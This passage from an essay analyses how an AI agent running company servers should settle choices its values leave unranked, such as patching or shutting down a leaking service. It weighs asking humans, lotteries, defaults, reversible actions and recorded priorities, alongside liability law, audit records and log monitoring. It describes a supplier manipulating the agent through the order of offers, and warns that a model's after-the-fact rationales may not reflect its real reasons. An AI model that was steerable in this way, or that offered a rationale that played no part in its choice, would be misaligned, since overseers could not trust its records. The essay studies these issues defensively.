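If the agent keeps the status quo, whoever set the starting point is mainly responsible. An engineer who makes restricted mode the default may think of it as a technical setting, although on some nights it will determine whether a hospital can read its records. This is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap, in which people aren't sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm. The company can close the gap by telling the engineer which choices the setting will control and having someone with authority approve the default. If nobody chose the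 default, the company is responsible for leaving it unset and can't excuse the result by saying that the agent did nothing.

When an agent takes a reversible action, someone has a duty to decide later whether to reverse it. If the agent shuts the service down at three so that a manager can reconsider at nine, it can honestly give the hospital that explanation, but the explanation only holds until nine. The manager may keep the service down, but she then needs a reason of her own. If she never reviews the case, the hospital has a new complaint, which is stronger because the company could have restarted the service. The hospital also can't recover the lost hours, so the company may owe compensation even if the manager reviews the shutdown on time.

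A commitment lets the company give the hospital a more definite answer, which is that it puts privacy first when its values don't otherwise rank the options. The hospital could then argue that this priority doesn't cover a case in which a patient's life is at risk, or that the company adopted it without consulting anyone who depends on the service. For this purpose, the agent itself doesn't need to have made a genuine commitment, as long as people with authority adopted the priority and will defend it.

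But a fixed priority can make the complaint about loss more serious. The hospital would lose its service in about half the leaks if a fair coin decided, but it loses service in nearly all of them under the priority. The company should warn the hospital in advance and discuss compensation or a backup before the next outage. It should also admit that its values permitted either choice. Otherwise it may fall into what Danaher calls illusionism, persuading itself that the hospital never had a serious claim.

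### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or emergency medical triage. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet. When they do, it will be hard to call an engineer who can only approve a single proposal within five minutes an effective overseer. But an agent that looks after ordinary company servers will probably fall outside the high-risk class.

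The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. An agent would not seem to be defective merely because it chose B over A when both were permissible. It would be easier to argue that an agent was defective if it overlooked a patch that was better at every admissible weight. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

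The directive would help the surgeon's patient more than the customer whose diagnosis leaked, because people can't claim under it for a loss of privacy alone. The customer would have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to compensation when an organisation breaks the regulation and causes them damage. If the company kept its data properly secure and the leak happened anyway, she may receive nothing, even though there is a moral case for compensating her.

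Duties to give reasons are the greatest legal difficulty for a lottery. In the United States, courts can set aside decisions of federal agencies that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Bouacida and Foucart take this to forbid random devices in administrative decisions and cite the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling in *Judulang v. Holder*. The court compared a rule on deportation to tossing a coin to explain why the rule was arbitrary, but the case didn't involve an actual lottery. Still, an agency would take a serious risk by letting an AI agent draw lots without a law that allowed it.

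Legislators can allow lotteries, as the American green card lottery shows. Bouacida and Foucart also quote England's 2014 school admissions code, which barred local authorities from using random allocation as their main way to fill oversubscribed schools. Some cities still used lotteries, but only when other criteria had failed to separate the applicants. An agent that draws lots only after ruling out every dominated option is in a similar position.

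Private companies seldom have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but they may have to explain automated ones. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. If a company decided by lottery, it could describe the options, the odds and the rule that led to the draw, but it couldn't give a losing customer a reason why someone else won instead. The company may therefore be able to meet a duty to explain its procedure, but not a duty to justify the particular result.

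### The record each strategy needs

Nobody can give any of these explanations a month later without a record. Whatever the strategy, the agent should store the facts it had, the options it considered and their scores, the range of weights, and its reason for ruling anything out. It should also store which version of the model and its instructions it was using. Each strategy then needs something more:

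| Strategy | What else the record has to show | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a human | What she saw, how long she had, what she could have chosen instead, and her answer | She does if she had real control; otherwise, whoever designed the request |
| Choose at random | Who allowed a draw for this kind of case and why, the odds, and the result | Whoever allowed the draw |
| Keep the status quo | What the starting point was, who set it, and whether they knew what it would decide | Whoever set or approved it |
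| Take the reversible action | Who must review it and by when, what the reversal would lose, and what the reviewer decided | The reviewer, once she has had time to act |
| Follow a priority | Who adopted it and why, whom they consulted, and why it covers this case | Whoever adopted it |

The agent should write its part of the record before it acts, because hindsight can affect how it describes the choice once the diagnosis has leaked. A company also shouldn't treat a language model's later explanation of why it patched as the record, since the model may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit old entries, and the record should describe the leaked data without copying it.

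The GDPR already requires organisations to document personal data breaches, including their effects and the response. The company could add the entry for the agent's choice to that record. It should also name a person whom the customer and the hospital can contact, because a complete log is of little use to them if nobody will explain it.

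## Putting the strategies in order for a given case

If a company's agent wakes an engineer one night and shuts down a service by itself the next, the company should be able to explain the difference. Each of the five strategies does well on some criteria and badly on others, so the company can't explain it by calling one of them the best.

| Strategy | Predictable in one case? | Predictable over many cases? | Who can steer it, and how | Who answers | What it takes |
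|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a human | Only that the agent will ask | Yes, if earlier answers guide later ones | Anyone who influences the request, through its wording, timing or volume | The person who answered, if she had real control; otherwise whoever designed the request | Delay and people's attention |
| Choose at random | No | Yes, as a proportion | Anyone who can get a second draw or add options | Whoever allowed the draw | Almost nothing, but it gives up what an answer would have added |
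| Keep the status quo | Yes, once the baseline is known | Yes | Whoever sets the baseline or applies the first fix | Whoever set or approved the baseline | Missed gains, and harm if the current state is bad |
| Take the reversible action | Yes, if the company publishes its list | Yes, with a lean towards privacy | Anyone who vouches that an action is reversible, or delays the review | The reviewer, once she has had time to act | The loss k whenever she reverses it |
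| Follow a priority | Yes | Yes | Whoever chooses the first cases, and later whoever describes the facts | Whoever adopted it | Discussion beforehand, and some cases it doesn't fit |

The last column partly depends on when people do the work of deciding. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) sorts strategies by this timing. A rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and very little afterwards. Delegation takes little beforehand and passes the work to someone else. Flipping a coin or taking a small, reversible step takes little at either time. The paper's example of heavy work at both times is Hamlet. A company would also do heavy work at both times if it wrote a long policy on leaks and still told its agent to ask about every leak.

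Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think rational people try to limit the sum of the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. Because the options are unranked, neither patching (A) nor shutting down (B) is a mistake. But the company can still miss the gain of 0.3 from acting on the weight its principal would settle on, and that gain lets us compare three of the strategies.

### Asking, reversing or following a priority

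Let d be what the company loses while the service leaks and the agent waits for an answer. As before, k is what the company loses if the agent shuts the service down and the principal then restarts it. If the principal is equally likely to settle on w = 0.4 or w = 0.6, asking is worth 6.3 − d on average and shutting down first is worth 6.3 − k/2. Asking is therefore better when d is less than k/2.

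This holds while k is below 0.6, the limit found earlier, so asking is never worth a delay that loses more than 0.3.

The outage lasts until she answers, so k grows with time. Suppose restarting loses 0.24, each hour of outage loses another 0.06, and the leak loses 0.02 a minute.

| Time until she answers | Ask while the service runs | Shut down, then ask |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.20 | 6.18 |
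| 20 minutes | 5.90 | 6.17 |
| 3 hours | well below 6.0 | 6.09 |
| 8 hours | well below 6.0 | 6.00 |

The two plans are equal at about six minutes. After six hours, k reaches 0.6, and the shutdown is effectively as final as the patch.

A recorded priority avoids both losses, but a decision made in advance won't fit every case. Let m be the share of cases in which the principal, had she seen the details, would have settled on the other end of the range. Each misfit loses 0.6. For example, the agent shuts down for a score of 5.8 when she would have patched for 6.4. If adopting the priority takes up people's time worth M points in total, and the priority then covers n cases, it averages

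6.3 − 0.6m − M/n

The priority beats asking when 0.6m + M/n is less than d, and beats shutting down first when the same sum is less than k/2. In the first row of the table, d is 0.1 and k/2 is a little over 0.12. With those values and an M/n of 0.05, the priority beats both as long as it is a poor fit for fewer than one case in twelve. If it covers so many cases that M/n is close to zero, the limit rises to one case in six.

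A priority for privacy has another advantage here. It leads the agent to shut the service down, and a reviewer can correct a misfit by restarting it, so the loss is k instead of 0.6. A priority for service leads the agent to patch, which nobody can correct afterwards.

### The order of the questions

Before it uses any of these strategies, the agent should have looked up the missing facts and dropped the dominated options. It can then work through these questions:

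1. **Does someone with an interest in the result control the offers, their order or their descriptions?** If so, the agent closes the list of options before it chooses, checks the facts itself, and keeps a record of what it gives up. This question comes first because the answer affects how the agent should carry out every later step.
2. **Has someone with authority already settled cases like this one?** If so, the agent follows the recorded priority.
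3. **Can a principal answer in time?** The agent asks if it expects to lose less than k/2 by waiting, or less than 0.3 if nobody can reverse any of the options.
4. **Can people undo one of the undominated options?** If they can do so in time and at a small enough loss, the agent takes that option and sets a date for the review.
5. **Do several people have equal claims?** If so, the agent makes one random draw, since any other rule would favour some of them.
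6. **Is the current state itself undominated?** If so, the agent keeps it.
7. **Are the stakes high?** If not, the agent draws. If they are, it takes the option whose worst total is highest, which in the leak is restricted mode (D), at 5.9.
8. **Will the case recur?** If so, the agent refers it to the principals afterwards, so that a priority can cover it next time.

The rule for equal claims comes before the status quo rule because the status quo rule would always favour whoever got there first. The status quo rule also comes late because waiting loses little when the current state does little harm, so the agent will usually have asked someone already and kept things as they are in the meantime.

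High stakes affect the middle of this list less than one might expect. If everything about a leak is ten times as serious, d, k and the gain of 0.3 all grow tenfold, so the comparison between asking and shutting down stays the same. But an engineer's sleep is worth no more than before, so it makes sense to wake her for smaller differences in score. High stakes also affect what the agent may do when nobody can help. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but often seems unfitting in a case like that of Sartre's student. An agent should therefore draw lots over something serious only if its principals have approved that in advance.

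### The leak in four versions

Suppose the engineer on call answers within five minutes, no priority exists yet, and nobody is trying to influence the agent. Asking while the service runs averages 6.20 and shutting down first averages 6.18, so the agent should ask, for a gain of about 0.02. If she doesn't answer after all, the agent loses 0.1 and still has to shut the service down. It should therefore ask first only if it is more than about 82% sure that she will answer. If it is less sure, it should shut the service down and message her at the same time. A slower leak would favour asking. At 0.01 a minute, the two plans would be level at about 13 minutes instead of six.

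If nobody can answer for three hours, shutting down first averages 6.09, against 6.0 for either final choice. The agent should stop the service, record who has to review the shutdown, and keep trying to reach the reviewer. This depends on the forecast that she is equally likely to settle on either weight. With k at 0.42, shutting down first loses its advantage over patching if she would restart the service more than about 59% of the time. The company can compare that figure with its reviewers' past decisions. The answer also depends on the length of the outage. If nobody will be available for eight hours, no option is worth reversing, and the agent goes on to the later questions. When the hospital and the customers whose records are leaking have equal claims, it chooses by random draw. When they don't, it can't keep the current state, because doing nothing is dominated, and for a serious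 leak it chooses restricted mode.

Suppose the same choice comes up a thousand times a month, or about 33 times a night. Under the approval fatigue assumed earlier, asking about all 33 leaks gains nothing. If each wait also loses 0.1, the agent does best by asking about six or seven leaks a night, which gains roughly 20 points a month. Shutting down first would leave 33 services waiting for review each morning, and the reviewers would tire in the same way. A priority that doesn't fit one case in ten gains 0.24 points per leak, or 240 a month, minus the time people spend adopting it.

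The priority doesn't have to fit very well. Ignoring the time spent adopting it, it would still be better than asking if it misfitted 45 of every 100 cases. To check the fit, the company can have someone decide 20 randomly chosen cases afresh each month without seeing what the agent did. If she disagrees with the agent on two of them, the misfit rate m is probably between 1% and 32%. This estimate is very rough, but the whole range is below 45%, which is enough to show that the priority is worth keeping.

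Giving privacy priority puts the loss on the people who depend on the service, a thousand times a month. If their claims are as strong as those of the people whose records leak, the company can instead adopt a lottery as its recorded rule. The agent would then patch between about 470 and 530 of the thousand services in most months. By the principal's scores, the lottery gives up about 240 points a month, so the company should choose it for fairness rather than ease.

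#### A supplier who chooses the order of offers

In the fourth version, the agent has scheduled the better patch (A+). A supplier offers it a shutdown and then the original patch. Accepting both offers would leave it 0.2 worse off. This is the money pump described earlier. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that an agent can avoid it by selecting deliberately, though not every way of selecting is safe.

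The procedure above drops dominated options and then uses something else to choose from the rest. Herlitz (2019) shows in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice* that such procedures can violate basic contraction consistency, which requires that an acceptable option stay acceptable when other options are removed. In *Nondeterminacy and Reasonable Choice*, a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he gives the example of someone who chooses wines by how enjoyable they are and settles unclear cases by how environmentally friendly the wines' production is.

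The same leak occurs if the company tells its agent to break deadlocks by speed. Suppose the original patch (A) takes one minute to apply, the shutdown (B) two, and the better patch (A+) ten. Between A and B, the agent picks A because it is faster. If someone adds A+ to the list, the agent drops A, since A+ beats it under every admissible weight, and then picks B because B is faster than A+. As with Levi's rule, anyone who wants the service stopped can make that happen by proposing A+.

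If the agent compares two options at a time, its choices form a cycle. It switches from A+ to B because B is faster, from B to A because A is faster, and from A to A+ because A+ is better. The supplier can repeat this cycle as often as he likes and charge a small fee each time the agent returns to A+.

*Rationalizing two-tiered choice* (Helzner, 2013) argues that two-stage rules such as Levi's don't fit easily into the usual framework for judging whether choices are consistent, and proposes a more general one. This may defend such rules against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't protect an agent from someone who controls the list of options.

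Herlitz instead accepts a second criterion only if it makes the first one more precise and the agent keeps using it in every later choice. For the wines, this could be a rule that a rich taste counts for more than a light one. For the leak, the agent has to settle on one weight between 0.4 and 0.6. At w = 0.45, B scores 6.1, A+ 6.0 and A 5.8, so the agent chooses B however the supplier arranges the list.

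If the company has recorded a priority that fixes a weight, the agent should use that weight. If it hasn't, and nobody can answer, the agent can draw one weight at random and keep it for the whole incident. If the weight is below about 0.467, the agent will swap A+ for B and then refuse A, and if it is higher, the agent will refuse B. It never ends up with A, because A+ beats A at every weight.

Drawing a weight also prevents the supplier from making a patch more likely by adding patches to the list, which would work if the agent replaced the equal draw between A and B with an equal draw among all the options. Suppose the supplier adds two patches, one scoring 8.1 on service and 3.9 on privacy and the other 7.9 and 4.1. Both tie with the shutdown at exactly w = 0.5, as A does, so the chance of a patch stays at one half.

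The status quo rule would also prevent the loss if nobody had tampered with the starting point. An engineer who saw the earlier offers would prevent it too. If all the offers arrive before the agent has to choose, their order no longer matters, and the agent can go back to the ordinary procedure. A fixed weight doesn't protect against false descriptions, so the agent still has to check the supplier's claims for itself.

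### When the strategies are unranked too

In the first version of the leak, asking has a slightly higher average score, but the averages depend on a forecast of what the engineer will decide. If she settles on w = 0.4, asking scores 6.1 and shutting down first scores 6.2. If she settles on 0.6, asking scores 6.3 and shutting down first scores about 6.16. Neither plan is better at both weights. If she answered a minute sooner, asking would score 0.02 higher at both weights, and the plans would still be unranked.

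The criteria in the comparison table also have no fixed weights. The hospital may care most about predictability, while the company's lawyers may care most about who answers for the outcome. So the agent, or whoever designs it, may be unable to rank the strategies. It then needs a way to choose among them, but it may be unable to rank the ways of choosing either, and something has to stop this regress.

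One way is for the principals to set a rule beforehand, which the liver researchers left to policymakers. Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social choice, nondeterminacy and public reasoning*, argue that criteria such as religious freedom can rule out some options even when they don't fully determine what a society should do. Those criteria can't justify a choice among the remaining options, so the society has to generate new reasons through public deliberation.

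The principals face the same regress, but they have the authority to end it. They have to decide whether to vote, look for consensus or leave the matter to a manager, and their values may not rank these methods. Even so, a committee's vote settles the question for its members, even if another procedure would have been just as reasonable. The agent lacks this authority, so nobody has to accept its choice of procedure merely because the agent made it.

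A second-order default is quicker. The company tells the agent which strategy to use unless something specific rules it out, so the agent doesn't compare strategies during a leak. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that people who tried to work out the best strategy on the spot would bring back most of the burdens the strategies were supposed to remove.

They also distinguish a rule with an exception from a presumption, which matters for how the company words the default. An agent can't apply the rule "Ask the engineer, except when she is asleep" if it doesn't know whether she is asleep. It can still act on the presumption "Assume she is unavailable until she replies." For the leak, a sensible default would be to shut the service down, message the engineer, and treat her as unavailable until she answers. As with the status quo rule, whoever sets the default greatly influences the results.

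The company could also accept that the stopping point is arbitrary. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, holds that when the reasons an agent knows don't single out an option, it has to decide in a way that doesn't rest on reasons. He distinguishes picking, randomising, deferring and judging, and thinks each may be appropriate in different circumstances. If the circumstances don't determine which method to use, his argument applies to that choice too, and the agent has to choose a method without a decisive reason.

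Herlitz has two doubts about stopping as soon as nothing better is available. He thinks "no alternative is better" justifies a choice less strongly than "this is at least as good as every alternative", and he takes seriously Chang's view that an arbitrary choice leaves something unresolved. Both doubts matter when the agent is choosing between a patch and a shutdown, where the totals differ by as much as 0.6. They matter less when it is choosing whether to ask or shut down first, where the difference is at most about 0.14 in the five-minute case. Here an arbitrary choice between strategies does less harm than one between the options themselves. This isn't true in general, since the agent could face a choice between very unequal strategies, such as asking someone and deleting the records.

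The three methods can work together. The principals should fix the rule for choices that are serious or frequent, because only they have the authority to give the people affected a reason for it. The agent needs a default for everything the principals haven't considered. An arbitrary stop is acceptable for what is left, such as whether to wait five minutes or six. Whoever picks the number should keep it, because a limit that changed from night to night would give outsiders something new to exploit.

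### Signs that the procedure is failing

A procedure that looks sensible can still go wrong in use, and the company will usually see this in its logs before anyone complains.

A rising referral rate is a warning sign. If the agent used to refer 5% of leaks to a human and now refers 15%, the leaks may have changed, the agent may have changed, or someone may be sending it many trivial choices. To find out, the company can run last year's cases through the agent again. If the agent now refers cases that it used to settle, a new version of the model or its instructions is probably responsible. If it treats the old cases as before, the company should look at where the new ones come from. A rate that falls to zero is also a warning, because the agent may have started to rank options that the company's values leave unranked.

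Another sign is that one option always wins. This should happen under a recorded priority, but not when the agent asks people who have no settled view. If each answer were equally likely to go either way, ten in a row would match only about once in 500 times. The engineers may be approving whichever option comes first, which the company can test by changing the order. If they aren't, they probably share a priority that nobody has written down. The company should then ask someone with authority to adopt or reject it, so that the agent can stop waking people to ask.

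The order in which options are presented may also affect the outcome. The company can run each past case twice, with the options in opposite orders, and count how often the result changes. It should use the same weight or random number both times, so that chance doesn't cause a difference. Where people made the choice, it can show the two orders to different engineers. The order in which events happened is a separate matter, because an agent that follows the status quo rule is supposed to consider its starting point.

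Herlitz's condition suggests a test the company can run at the same time, which is to remove a losing option and run the case again. If a different option now wins, the agent's second criterion depends on which options are listed, and anyone who can add to the list can influence the result. An agent that breaks deadlocks by speed would fail this test if the company removed A+ from the three options above.

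For reversible actions, the company should monitor the reviews. If reviewers often miss the deadline, the agent is making final choices that everyone believes are temporary. If they meet it but almost never restart a service, either they agree with the shutdowns or they have stopped reading the files. A few cases with an obvious reason to restart would show which. Before the agent goes into use, the company should decide how many missed reviews or changed results it will tolerate, and who will suspend the procedure if that limit is exceeded. Otherwise, the people who notice the problem will have to decide this during the next leak.
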